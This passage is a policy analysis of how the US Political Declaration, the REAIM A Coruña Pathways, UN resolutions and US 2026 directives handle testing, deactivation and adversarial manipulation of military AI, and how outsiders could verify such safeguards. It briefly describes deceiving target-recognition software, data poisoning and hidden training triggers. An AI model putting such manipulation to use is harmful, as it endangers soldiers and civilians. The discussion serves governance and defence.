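The UN Secretary-General's 2025 report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, summarises states' submissions on the opportunities and challenges of military AI. It is useful for finding national policies, but a poor test of whether endorsing states kept the promise in paragraph J. The General Assembly had asked for views on military AI and international peace, not for progress reports on the Declaration, which most of its members had not endorsed. A state may have left paragraph J out of its submission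 simply because the General Assembly had not asked about it.

### How the American-led process ended

Just Security reported in 2026 that the process stopped with the change of administration in 2025. The change was more gradual in official documents. The American submission to the Secretary-General still presented the Declaration as a forum that the United States had created "in the spirit of collaboration". It put the number of endorsers at 58, unchanged since November 2024.

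The submission also used the Declaration to argue against any new regulatory process under the UN, and it warned against "vague new standards" such as meaningful human control. The Declaration already gave governments a forum for discussing practical steps, which made it easier to argue that the UN did not need another one.

The United States delivered its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* to the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, on 27 October 2025. The statement did not mention the Declaration. It praised "secure, robust, and resilient" AI for reducing unintentional harm in war, called American practice the "global gold standard", and rejected efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies.

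Ten days later the committee approved a resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, which had supported a similar resolution in 2024, voted against this one, as did Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The United States' *Explanation of vote* said that the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over AI and American forces. It added that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

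None of these objections applies to the Declaration, which is voluntary, lies outside the UN and was written in Washington. The delegation said that it welcomed engagement with other nations "outside the UN". It cited the Pentagon's early policy on autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's ethical principles as evidence of leadership, but it did not cite the Declaration, which 57 other governments had endorsed at America's request. This omission suggests that the US government no longer wanted to use the Declaration.

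The United States declined to endorse the A Coruña document in February 2026, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. It also stayed away from a three-day UN discussion of military AI in Geneva that June, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

### Speed and testing in the January 2026 strategy

The Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, stated the new priorities most clearly. In a strategy dated 9 January, the Department of War (2026) ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment usually means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend, so this instruction nearly amounts to accepting some of the unintended behaviour that paragraph J is meant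 to limit.

The strategy requires the department to eliminate "blockers" in areas including "test and evaluation and certification" and authorisations to operate, the security approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. The rule that autonomous weapons undergo tests against adaptive adversaries comes from a Pentagon directive, so the board could apparently waive it. This does not show that the board has done so, and some testing bureaucracy may deserve to go, but officials who want to skip a slow trial can now ask the board for a waiver.

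Another target is to deploy the latest AI models from commercial suppliers within 30 days of their public release. If testers had all 30 days and ran 10 independent trials a day, they could complete 300 trials. If none failed, the 3/n rule would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1% for the conditions they tested. They would have to start again with the next model, because the old results apply to a different program. Early access or automation could allow more trials, but the strategy does not mention either.

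Frequent updates can also help against an enemy, because a pattern that fools one version of a program may not fool the next. The strategy calls for updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". One of its main projects brings combat units and technology companies together to test ways of fighting with AI and against it. Another develops simulations meant to keep American forces ahead of opponents that use AI. These projects could expose weaknesses that a conventional trial would miss.

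However, the department's AI office must report on how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, and future funding will depend mainly on usage and effect. A weapon that fails often should eventually score badly for its effect on missions, but a rare weakness that an enemy is saving for a war would not lower the score until then.

The strategy mentions responsible AI only in a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". The passage under that heading covers ideological bias in models and suppliers' restrictions on lawful military use, but not detecting failures or switching systems off. The strategy does not mention the Declaration.

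### The June 2026 memorandum

Five months later the president signed a memorandum that covers safeguards much more fully. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. It too requires faster adoption of AI, but it also makes "assurance" one of four policy pillars and requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

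Two of the memorandum's definitions overlap closely with the Declaration. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This goes further than paragraph I, which calls for testing only within a system's well-defined uses. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". This covers both parts of paragraph J, noticing a problem and responding to it, although the memorandum does not explicitly mention deactivation.

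| Subject | Declaration | January strategy | June memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | "Appropriate and rigorous", throughout a system's life | An area with "blockers" to eliminate | "Rigorous", with standard methods for all agencies |
| Conditions | Within well-defined uses | Continuous experiments in the field | Robustness extends beyond intended conditions |
| Noticing and responding to failure | Examples of appropriate safeguards | No mention | Part of "controllability" |
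| Enemy interference | No mention | Faster updates, experiments in fighting against AI | Adversaries must not be able to disable or degrade systems |
| Informing the public | "Appropriate information" on implementation | No mention | Test methods, "where appropriate" |

The unusually explicit passage on adversaries requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system that American forces depend on. No agency can literally ensure this, because a jammer will degrade a drone's link regardless of the manufacturer's contract.

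The mention of contracts suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly about suppliers. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, connects the memorandum with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans from the military's use of its Claude models. The requirement also offers some protection against enemies, because if a supplier can switch off a military system remotely, so can anyone who breaks into the supplier's computers.

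The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", which includes detecting and recovering from "technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks". Paragraph J has no such phrase. None of the memorandum's operative provisions uses the term, so agencies have no explicit instruction to carry out incident response unless the classified annex announced in the memorandum contains one.

Much depended on documents not yet issued, including an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which is apparently still pending. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard testing methods for review. The memorandum sets no date for publishing the methods and allows some to remain secret. It also includes plans for a national AI test range, if Congress funds it.

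The memorandum imposes firmer consequences on suppliers than anything in the Declaration. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, and exemptions can last no more than a year. A company that kept delivering easily deceived software could in principle lose its contracts. The rule does not help when a commander fields a poorly tested system, and the memorandum gives nobody outside the government a right to enforce it.

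The memorandum may even have reduced outside checking. It replaced NSM-25, a Biden-era directive under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian standards body, had a role in voluntary testing of the most advanced models. NIST is part of the US government but outside the defence establishment, so its involvement was a modest form of outside verification. The new approach brings testing in-house, according to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

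Commentators disagree about the direction of the memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed, whereas Klare sees a more cautious administration. They measure the change from different starting points. The memorandum puts more weight on speed than NSM-25 did, and more weight on testing than the administration's own earlier documents, including the January strategy.

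### Whether the American commitment lapsed

The United States still seems to endorse the Declaration formally. There is no known public notice of withdrawal, neither the January strategy nor NSPM-11 renounces the Declaration, and the 2025 submission included the United States among the Declaration's supporters. However, a government that has only endorsed a political text can stop acting on it without giving notice.

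The argument that the Declaration lapsed in practice rests on the promises at the end of its text, where endorsing states said they would continue discussing the measures, promote them to others and release information about implementing them. The United States cannot do any of this through domestic policy alone. It has no visible forum left for the discussions, and its most important later statements on military AI do not mention the Declaration. It favors "engagement" outside the UN, but this has not led to another plenary.

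The case for continuity rests on paragraphs H, I and J. American rules on these subjects are older than the Declaration, which partly reflected them. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the Pentagon's 2012 directive was already meant to minimise the likelihood and consequences of failures in autonomous weapons. The 2023 version remains in force, and NSPM-11 requires robustness and control in broader terms than the Declaration does. American engineers therefore have no less reason to test drones against jamming now that diplomats have stopped meeting.

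Both are right about different parts of the text. The international promises have lapsed in practice, while the technical safeguards remain in American policy, at least formally. Those safeguards are less secure than they were in 2023, because the Pentagon is rewriting its directive and has a board that can waive its requirements. It is also hard to credit the Declaration with them, because the United States adopted them before the Declaration and would probably have kept them without it.

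The end of the process probably matters more to smaller endorsing states, which lack a directive or test range like the American ones. Their commitments did not depend on Washington's, and four of the five governments leading the working groups were not American. Canada and Portugal could have continued the work on records and training, and Austria the work on oversight. Bahrain would have found it harder to lead the assurance group alone, because the group had relied on American expertise. None of the four appears to have called another meeting.

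## February 2026: the A Coruña Pathways to Action

Eighty-five states met in A Coruña for the third REAIM summit, less than four weeks after the Pentagon ordered faster adoption of AI in its January strategy. The outcome document, the Pathways to Action, is the first of the four texts to mention that an opponent might manipulate military AI. It also has the fewest endorsing states, and neither the United States nor China endorsed it.

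Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands prepared for the summit with five regional consultations, in partnership with France, Kenya and Pakistan, according to *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), a report by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The drafters also used much of the work of the Global Commission, which the Dutch had launched at the first summit, but they included very little of what it recommended for when a system goes wrong.

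### An opponent in the text

In paragraph 11, REAIM calls it "critical" to consider risks such as "cyber threats and adversarial manipulation of data, models and outputs". An enemy could manipulate all three in the tank-finding program. Patterned netting changes the data the program receives without requiring access to the army's computers. A saboteur who plants a hidden trigger during training changes the model. An intruder who relabels a tank as a lorry on the operator's screen, after the program has classified it correctly, changes the output. Snow is not adversarial manipulation, so it belongs under "reliability", which the same paragraph lists separately.

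An official who wanted to spend nothing on the problem could still insist that "data" means stored files, not the view from a camera. That is much harder to argue than the Blueprint equivalent, which only required saying that a "malfunction" is an accident.

Paragraph 17 calls for stronger measures to protect the "integrity, availability and confidentiality" of data, the three standard aims of information security, and to reduce the risk of "poisoning or other manipulation". Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the data, and poisoning is an attack on it. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the data. The data on the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia was not confidential, because its computer was unencrypted and Ukrainian experts could learn from it what the drone was built to recognise.

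Availability means that data are accessible when needed, so it could cover jamming, which cuts off the operator's picture. But the Pathways mention neither jamming nor electronic warfare by name, and a ministry's data-protection office may not consider a battlefield radio link its responsibility. The only manipulators the paragraph mentions are "non-state actors, including terrorist groups". The word "also" before that phrase implies that the drafters had hostile armies in mind too, though the paragraph doesn't mention them.

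### Testing, records and research

The image-recognition program in the example can fail without changing, because the enemy has found a new pattern that fools it. Paragraph 14 is the first provision in any of the texts to address this. It covers risk assessments before deployment, with regular updates as "systems, operational environments and threat landscapes evolve". News of the new pattern is therefore a reason to reassess even a program that never learns. The Declaration's sentence on monitoring does not cover programs of that kind.

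An official can update a risk assessment at a desk in an afternoon without running new tests, such as flying a drone over a netted tank. The paragraph is also carelessly drafted. It begins "Consider risk assessments" and continues "and to regularly update such assessments", so it is unclear whether states should update them or only consider doing so.

Paragraph 15, on testing, links each system to "defined use cases for which they have been tested and validated". The Declaration calls on states to define a system's uses and then test it within them. The Pathways wording suggests a stricter approach, in which the tests determine the uses. If the trials included only undisguised tanks, the program is validated only for finding undisguised tanks, and a commander who relies on it against an army that can hide its tanks under netting has gone beyond the validated use. The paragraph does not forbid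 that, but the commander would at least be able to find out that the program had not been validated for it.

The same paragraph calls for requirements "proportionate to intended benefits and risks". Greater risk calls for harder tests, but a ministry that wants to deploy a weapon quickly might argue that its great usefulness justifies easier ones.

The reference to procurement may be the part of paragraph 15 that helps small states most. It suggests building testing requirements into purchases, and a country without a test range could use this to demand, before paying, that a manufacturer demonstrate how its drones perform against deception. But Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) reports that speakers on the summit's opening panel recommended shortening military procurement to keep up with AI. It objects that procurement takes time partly because buyers use that time to check that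 a system is fit for service.

Several other paragraphs would help an army learn from a deception after it had happened, or warn others about it:

- Paragraph 18 calls for audit trails, incident reporting and a record of lessons learned. If a drone hits a bus, a good log would let engineers see what the camera recorded and which label the software gave it. The paragraph does not define an incident, and a tank that the program never noticed may not look like one.
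- Paragraph 20 adds digital forensics and after-action reviews, as measures to "consider".
- Paragraph 21 encourages each state to appoint a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer. If an ally discovers a new kind of netting, it helps to know whom to call.
- Paragraph 23 lists voluntary confidence-building measures, including visits to facilities and exchanges of methods for assessing risk, subject to national security. It also suggests crisis communication. Suppose someone feeds a drone false position data and it strays across a border. A government with a direct line to its neighbour could explain that it had not sent the drone there.
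- Paragraph 25 supports research on AI security and reliability, including robustness and interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs.

The noun "robustness" appears only in paragraph 25. The Pathways treats resilience and security as things to assess now, and robustness as a subject for researchers. That is partly fair because published defences against deceptive patterns perform unevenly, but armies already use systems that need robustness.

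### Nothing about switching off

The Pathways does not mention disengaging or deactivating a system. "Decommissioning" in paragraph 9 means retiring equipment at the end of its life. Paragraph 1 lists "loss of control" among the risks, but no later paragraph offers a remedy.

The document also lacks provisions for detecting failures in the field. The word "monitoring" appears once, as a stage in a system's life between deployment and decommissioning. Paragraph 14 recognises a need to consider "unanticipated, emergent behaviours", though this applies before a system goes into use. The training in paragraph 13 should teach operators a system's limitations, which would give them a better chance of noticing that the software had mistaken a bus for an armoured vehicle. The document does not address what they could do in the seconds left to act, so a state could follow all 28 paragraphs and still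 field a drone that nobody can recall.

The Declaration has the opposite gap. Paragraph J covers detection and deactivation but does not mention an enemy. A government that has endorsed both texts could reasonably conclude from them together that its safeguards should work against manipulation, although neither text includes that commitment.

### An invitation

In paragraph 7, the endorsing states "invite all stakeholders, as applicable", to do everything set out from paragraph 8 onwards. The stakeholders include the states themselves, along with companies, universities and campaign groups. The text does not use the words "commit" or "will". Press reports made it sound firmer than it is, as they had with the earlier texts. Dawn, for example, described the endorsing states as signing a commitment to 20 principles.

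Some of the invitations to states are odd. Paragraph 8 invites them to comply with international law, which already binds them, and paragraph 27 invites them to invite industry to work on user interfaces.

The drop in firmness from the Blueprint is smaller than it first looks, because the Blueprint also opened with an invitation, although it did use "commit" three times. The drafters in A Coruña may have chosen "invite" because states were willing to accept more detail only if it remained optional. The drafters were also addressing everyone at once, and a university cannot commit to maintaining a navy's audit trails, but this is a less likely reason. Paragraphs 13 to 21 are headed as recommendations for the national level, and most of them make sense only for governments, so the drafters could easily have used a stronger verb there.

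### What the Global Commission had recommended

The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) had 17 commissioners and a chair, Byung-se Yun. Its members included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Michael Horowitz, who had spoken for the Pentagon about the Declaration. In September 2025 the commission published *Responsible by Design*, which argues that armed forces should build legal and ethical compliance into AI from the earliest planning stage. The Pathways takes note of the report in paragraph 4 and adopts its slogan in paragraph 9.

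The report discusses enemies far more directly than any of the four texts. It calls the military environment "inherently adversarial", with adaptive opponents who look for weaknesses in every type of engagement. Its list of common machine learning limitations separates brittleness, which is poor performance on inputs unlike the training data, from "vulnerability to external interference". Its examples of interference are attacks on the model and its training, such as poisoning and hidden back doors. Deceptive inputs come up later, in a passage on documentation. Civilian developers often publish short summaries of a model's performance and limits, but GC REAIM considers these insufficient for armed forces, whose models must also withstand "spoofing, deception, and electronic warfare tactics".

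The table compares its recommendations on robustness with the Pathways.

| Subject | GC REAIM | Pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Protection against manipulation and spoofing | Protection against poisoning and other manipulation (17) |
| Records | Audit trails covering training data, model settings, software patches and human interventions | Audit trails and documentation (18) |
| Incidents | Reports on malfunctions and "adversarial exploits"; an international repository | Incident reporting, without a list or a repository (18) |
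| Testing | As robust as for other safety-critical systems; more frequent for systems that keep learning | Robust, in proportion to benefits and risks (15) |
| Testing standards | States publish them | No equivalent |
| Stopping a system | "Termination obligations" | No equivalent |
| Alerting operators | When a system meets an unexpected situation that may threaten the lives of protected persons | No equivalent |
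| Peer review | Armed forces assess themselves and review each other | No equivalent |
| Treaty | A binding agreement on preventing AI incidents | Voluntary crisis communication (23) |

The entries on stopping a system and alerting operators would have filled the largest gap in the Pathways. Their absence does not necessarily mean that governments rejected them. "Termination obligations" appears in only one sentence, at the end of a recommendation about audit trails, and GC REAIM does not explain the phrase, so a drafter could easily have overlooked it. It presumably means a duty to stop using a system in certain circumstances. The alerts are for situations that endanger civilians and other people whom the law protects, so they would apply to the bus but not to the missed tank.

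Peer review and published testing standards are prominent in the report and would have required governments to give up some secrecy. Ministries in Spain, the Netherlands, South Korea, Kenya, Singapore and the United Kingdom had commented on drafts, so the summit's organisers knew about these proposals. Review by another army could also have made trials harder to pass, since a visiting team would try tricks that the army's own team had not thought of.

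The proposed treaty would have done less for robustness. Its model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for peacetime encounters between their ships and aircraft. GC REAIM argues that the agreement worked because it dealt with one way that a war nobody wanted could start. A similar agreement could reduce the danger from accidents and from deception by a third party, but it would not stop an army from deliberately hanging netting over its tanks during a war.

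RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) finds two of the report's five core recommendations in the Pathways: grounding military AI in law and ethics, and adopting national policies that keep humans responsible. It finds that the Pathways omit the other three, which are a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts. RSIS attributes the omission of the nuclear agreement to nuclear-armed states that want no conditions on their arsenals, and the other two omissions to the cost of new institutions. Paragraph 24 does mention "knowledge-sharing hubs" and directories of contacts, which are a cheaper version of the network.

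### Forty-five endorsing states

On the closing day, 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the Pathways, according to Dawn. Just Security later counted 39 endorsers, and RSIS counted 40 on 26 February. By July 2026, Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed 45. The Blueprint's total also rose after the Seoul summit, from 61 to the 63 that GC REAIM reports. The Pathways still has over a quarter fewer endorsers than the Blueprint.

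Nearly two-thirds of the 45 states that endorsed the Pathways are European, and three of the 45 have nuclear weapons (France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom). Ukraine, which has the most recent experience among them of using drones under jamming, is also an endorser. Norway and the Philippines endorsed the Pathways after staying out of the Declaration at first. Chile, Ecuador and Panama also endorsed the Pathways, although no Latin American state was among the Declaration's first 45 endorsers.

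Just Security noted that no government had officially explained its decision, so the reported reasons come from delegates and commentators. Several delegates told reporters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made countries hesitant to sign joint agreements, and RSIS mentions alarm at the time over a possible American annexation of Greenland. Horowitz and Kahn argue in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that governments unsure of their standing with the great powers find it hard to sign principles those powers might oppose. They add that the American and Chinese delegations were much smaller than in Seoul.

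Poland and the three Baltic states, which border Russia and rely heavily on American protection, are missing from the Spanish list. Their absence fits the explanation, but Finland and Norway also border Russia and endorsed the text.

Other explanations concern the content. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR, who advised on the process, told reporters that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Just Security also links the absence of key states to the move to more detailed measures. Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible restrictions but fear being the only ones to accept them.

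The dilemma is real for limits on what a weapon may do, but it hardly applies to robustness, because an army that makes its drones harder to deceive benefits even if its rivals do nothing. Testing takes time, and a government that believes it is in a race may resent the delay, but a delay is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a weapon.

The United States would most likely have declined a vaguer document too, because its government had turned against collective statements on military AI months earlier. Many observers attributed China's refusal to endorse the Seoul document to its paragraph on nuclear weapons. The Pathways has no such paragraph, and China still did not endorse it. China's reasons may have changed in the meantime, but the nuclear wording was evidently not the only obstacle.

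### Whether the trade was worth it

There is no evidence that the clearer language on manipulation drove away any endorsers, including the powerful ones. None of the reported objections concerns paragraphs 11 or 17, and four months after the summit the American memorandum NSPM-11 included "adversarial attacks" in a definition. If the drafters had added the same words to the Blueprint in 2024, they would probably have lost few endorsers or none.

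The lack of a US endorsement is mostly a practical loss for the Pathways. A directive already requires American forces to test against adaptive adversaries, and endorsing the Pathways would not have made those tests more demanding. But the endorsing states, many of which buy American equipment, have lost a partner with test ranges and long experience. The lack of a Chinese endorsement is worse in one respect. China's armed forces have made no comparable public promise, and had China endorsed the Pathways, other states could have pointed to its support for a text that names enemy manipulation.

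For the 45 endorsing states, the new wording is broader in scope, but its verb, "invite", is the weakest in any of the four documents. A defence ministry official who wants money for trials against deception can now cite a text that the government has endorsed, though a colleague who opposes the spending can cite the word "invite" in reply.

Horowitz and Kahn suggest that REAIM could take over some of the training and assistance that the Declaration's endorsing states had been organising. If it did, there would again be a forum for the assurance group's subjects, including safeguards and deactivation. But the summit ended without a host for a fourth meeting, and RSIS doubted whether there would be one.

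### The UN resolutions

South Korea and the Netherlands had meanwhile taken the subject to the UN General Assembly, where nearly every state has a vote and the texts are more general. *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), number 79/239, does not address adversarial manipulation. It mentions "appropriate safeguards" only in the preamble, among the things the Assembly is "mindful" of. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views for a single report on opportunities and challenges. States did not have to reply, and the request did not cover how they test their systems.

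Resolution 80/58 passed on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The summary in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* mentions neither manipulation nor reports by states. The resolution's main product was a three-day meeting in Geneva where states could share their perspectives and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, was to write a factual summary.

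At that meeting, from 15 to 17 June 2026, many participants warned that military AI raises the risk of escalation and civilian casualties by speeding up decisions and making errors and malfunctions more likely, Arms Control Today reported. Its account does not mention errors caused by an enemy. Participants discussed voluntary measures, including information exchanges between states, but reached no consensus. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, thought the meeting could grow into a permanent forum, but that the great powers' reluctance would make this difficult.

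The Assembly's First Committee adopted a third resolution on 30 October 2026 with 171 votes in favour, as Nguyen reported in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). It provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI. States could use the dialogue to discuss both manipulation and reporting, but it would not oblige them to report anything. Governments agreed in November to continue separate talks on autonomous weapons and left open whether any eventual rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

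## What an outside observer could check

None of the four texts assigns anyone to check what endorsing states do. A journalist, a rival government or a member of parliament has to rely on what a state does in public and whatever else it chooses to release. With that information, they can judge some of the commitments, but mostly not the ones that determine whether a weapon keeps working under attack.

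### Ten commitments and who holds the evidence

The table treats every "should" and "invite" as a promise by the state to do what the text describes. A state cannot strictly breach an invitation, so "breach" here means only that the state has not done what the text describes.

| Commitment | What would count as a breach | Who holds the evidence | Could an outsider see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce support for the text (Declaration, closing list) | No public statement | Everyone | Yes |
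| Develop a national strategy (Call, 19) | No strategy exists | The government | Yes, if the government publishes it |
| Appoint a national focal point (Pathways, 21) | Nobody holds the post | The government | Yes, by asking for a name |
| Discuss testing and monitoring (Blueprint, 10) | The state stays away from every meeting | Hosts and other delegations | Attendance yes, content rarely |
| Exchange lessons learnt with other states (Call, 14) | The state shares nothing | The governments involved | Rarely |
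| Release "appropriate information" (Declaration, closing list) | Complete silence | Anyone who can search its publications | Silence yes, with effort; adequacy no |
| Keep audit trails and report incidents (Pathways, 18) | Missing logs, unreported incidents | Armed forces and manufacturers | No |
| Test appropriately and rigorously (Declaration, I) | Tests too light for the risk | The ministry, test ranges, contractors | No |
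| Protect data from poisoning (Pathways, 17) | Weak protection or none | The ministry, contractors, perhaps an intruder | No |
| Guard against failures, for example by detection and deactivation (Declaration, J) | No adequate safeguard | The ministry, the manufacturer, perhaps an enemy | Only after a capture or a public failure |

Someone outside the ministry can confirm that a state has endorsed a text, published a strategy, named a focal point or attended meetings, because each of these happens on a particular day. Working safeguards, adequate tests and a shutdown function that survives attack are properties of the equipment and the organisations that run it, so an outsider could confirm them only with access to the system, and usually only by attacking it.

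A state's acts are a poor guide to the properties of its systems. The United States has stopped convening the endorsing states and declined the latest REAIM text, so it would now do badly on the top half of the table, but its forces work under a directive that requires tests against adaptive adversaries. A small state could do everything in the top half and still buy drones that nobody has tested against deception.

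The exception in the last row comes from war. Ukrainian specialists who examined the drones used in Zaporizhzhia reported that they had no antennas for contact with an operator, so nobody could have recalled them. An antenna would not have proved that the link could survive jamming. Wreckage can therefore show that a safeguard is missing, but it can rarely show that one works. Russia has endorsed none of the four texts, so it did not breach them by using these drones.

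### What the word "appropriate" does

Six of the Declaration's ten measures contain "appropriate" or "appropriately", as does the promise to release information. Steene and Jenks tie the word to the consequences of a failure, which is a real standard. But the same ministry estimates those consequences, chooses the safeguard and decides whether it is strict enough.

A vague rule can still have force if a court applies it. Drivers must take reasonable care, for example, and when a driver hits someone, a court can hear from the injured person and decide whether the driver's care was reasonable. The wording of these commitments is equally vague, but no court decides whether a state has met them.

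Even repeated failures would not refute an endorsing state's claim that its safeguards were appropriate. If its drone hit a bus, for example, the ministry could tell a journalist that the safeguards were appropriate because paragraph J is about mitigating risks and even a good safeguard sometimes fails.

If the ministry had announced beforehand that at most one strike in 1,000 would hit the wrong target, evidence could contradict its claim. Five wrong targets in 1,000 strikes would be strong evidence against it, because if the true rate were one in 1,000 and failures were independent, five or more would occur only about 0.4% of the time. The journalist would still need to know how many strikes there had been, which armies seldom reveal. Five wrong targets in one afternoon might also all result from a single enemy trick, in which case the failures would not be independent.

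### Why missiles are easier

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a problem that inspectors faced under the US-Soviet Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and inspectors could not tell the two apart from the outside. Experts developed an instrument that distinguished them by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that this kind of verification works because trained people can repeat a physical measurement and compare it with an objective standard, and that AI has nothing comparable.

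Two drones of the same model, with the same camera and weight, could differ only in that one runs an extra program to defend against patterned netting. No external measurement would distinguish them. An inspector with a copy of the software could establish which programs were installed, but could not tell just by reading it how well they resist deception. Fujimoto and Benz judge interpretability research too immature to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept, so the inspector would have to test the program by attacking it.

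The result would also go out of date. Unlike an SS-20 missile, a drone can become easier or harder to fool overnight through a software update. If a drone gets a new version every month and inspectors come three times a year, they see at most three of the 12 versions. They could check a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the program's files, to confirm that the version in the field is the one that was tested. This check would be valuable, but it requires access to deployed weapons, and an army is likely to update its software most often during a war, when it will be least willing to admit inspectors.

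By the 3/n rule, a run of trials without failures bounds the likely failure rate only for attacks like those tested, not for attacks that nobody has tried yet. Missile inspectors have a similar problem with missiles hidden in a forest, but those missiles already exist, so inspectors can search for them with satellites. The netting pattern that will defeat next year's software may not exist until an enemy technician designs it.

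Agreements can end even when good instruments exist to verify them. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. An analysis from Uppsala University (2026) concludes that verification is possible but requires mutual trust when both sides feel vulnerable, and that this trust no longer exists.

### How far secrecy excuses silence

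Publishing a list of the attacks a system withstood also helps an enemy choose which attack to try next. In a hypothetical case, an opponent knows 20 ways to deceive a target-recognition program, two of which work, but has time to prepare only one. If the opponent picks at random, the chance of success is 10%. If the army publishes a list of 12 methods that its program resisted, the opponent can pick from the other eight, and the chance rises to 25%. If the army instead published the two methods that worked, the chance would be 100%.

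This is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but it is much stronger for a new interceptor battery that no enemy has examined than for a cheap drone that armies fly by the thousand and constantly lose. An opponent who has captured one of these drones can try all 20 methods on it in a workshop, so the published list saves them only a little time.

States also have less technical reasons to keep quiet. Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that governments with advanced military AI are unlikely to admit its limitations, which could expose gaps in their military effectiveness. They would probably refuse to publish even "system cards", the summaries of capabilities and limitations that some civilian developers release. Miotto adds that experts are unsure how far anyone can test such systems, so a ministry may be silent partly because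 it does not know what the limitations are.

Inspections raise the same fear. In August 2022, six months after Russia invaded Ukraine, its defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, argued that without trust a verification mechanism becomes a source of intelligence. Rosa Hernández quotes the remark in *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (2023). His argument was self-serving, but any defence ministry would recognise the worry.

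Outsiders struggle to tell a careful ministry from a negligent one because both stay silent. Several kinds of information would help, but the risks of disclosing them vary widely.

Test procedures are the safest details to publish. A state can disclose a rule that testers must try to deceive a weapon before it enters service, and again after major changes, without revealing which tricks succeed. The Pentagon has had a public rule on adversarial testing since 2023 and evidently sees no danger in it. The REAIM Pathways suggests that states share their methods for assessing risk "where consistent with national security", and sharing most general methods would meet that condition.

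A ministry could also name the office that approves systems and report how many it approved or rejected in a year. The Pentagon already names the officials but has declined to discuss specific weapons. A yearly total would reveal little about any particular weapon, unless the army had only one of that kind.

Incident counts are more sensitive, because an enemy who tried a new deception in March could check whether the March figure jumped. An annual total across all systems, published a year late, would mostly prevent that. The larger problem is interpreting the count. Tanks that the software never detected will not appear in it, and an army that investigates thoroughly will report more incidents than one that doesn't. Still, a report of no incidents from an army that had spent a year fighting under heavy jamming would deserve close scrutiny.

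A ministry could share detailed results with people outside it who have security clearances, such as members of an allied army. The ally may use the same equipment, and it has good reason to want the truth before fighting alongside the ministry's forces. The two governments could then announce that a review had taken place without disclosing the findings. Allies can be too polite to each other, and every extra reader increases the risk of a leak, but this would be true outside verification.

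A national auditor is another possibility, and it can evidently publish useful criticism of a military AI project without listing the project's weaknesses. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 review of the Pentagon's project to connect US and allied forces through shared data and AI. In it, the US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, publicly recommended that the Pentagon set up a framework to guide investment and measure progress, and find a way to share lessons.

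The need for secrecy is a good reason to withhold test results and lists of attacks, but it does not explain why a government would withhold its general procedures.

### Two non-binding arrangements that leave a record

The four texts could be less vague and still be non-binding. The Hague Code of Conduct is also a political commitment, which states adopted in 2002 to restrain the spread of ballistic missiles that can carry weapons of mass destruction. It now has 146 subscribing states, according to NTI's *Hague Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation (HCOC)*. The Code has no inspectors or penalties, but each state is supposed to submit an annual declaration about its missiles and space rockets and notify the others before a launch. Other countries' radars and satellites can detect a large launch, so a state cannot easily hide a failure to notify.

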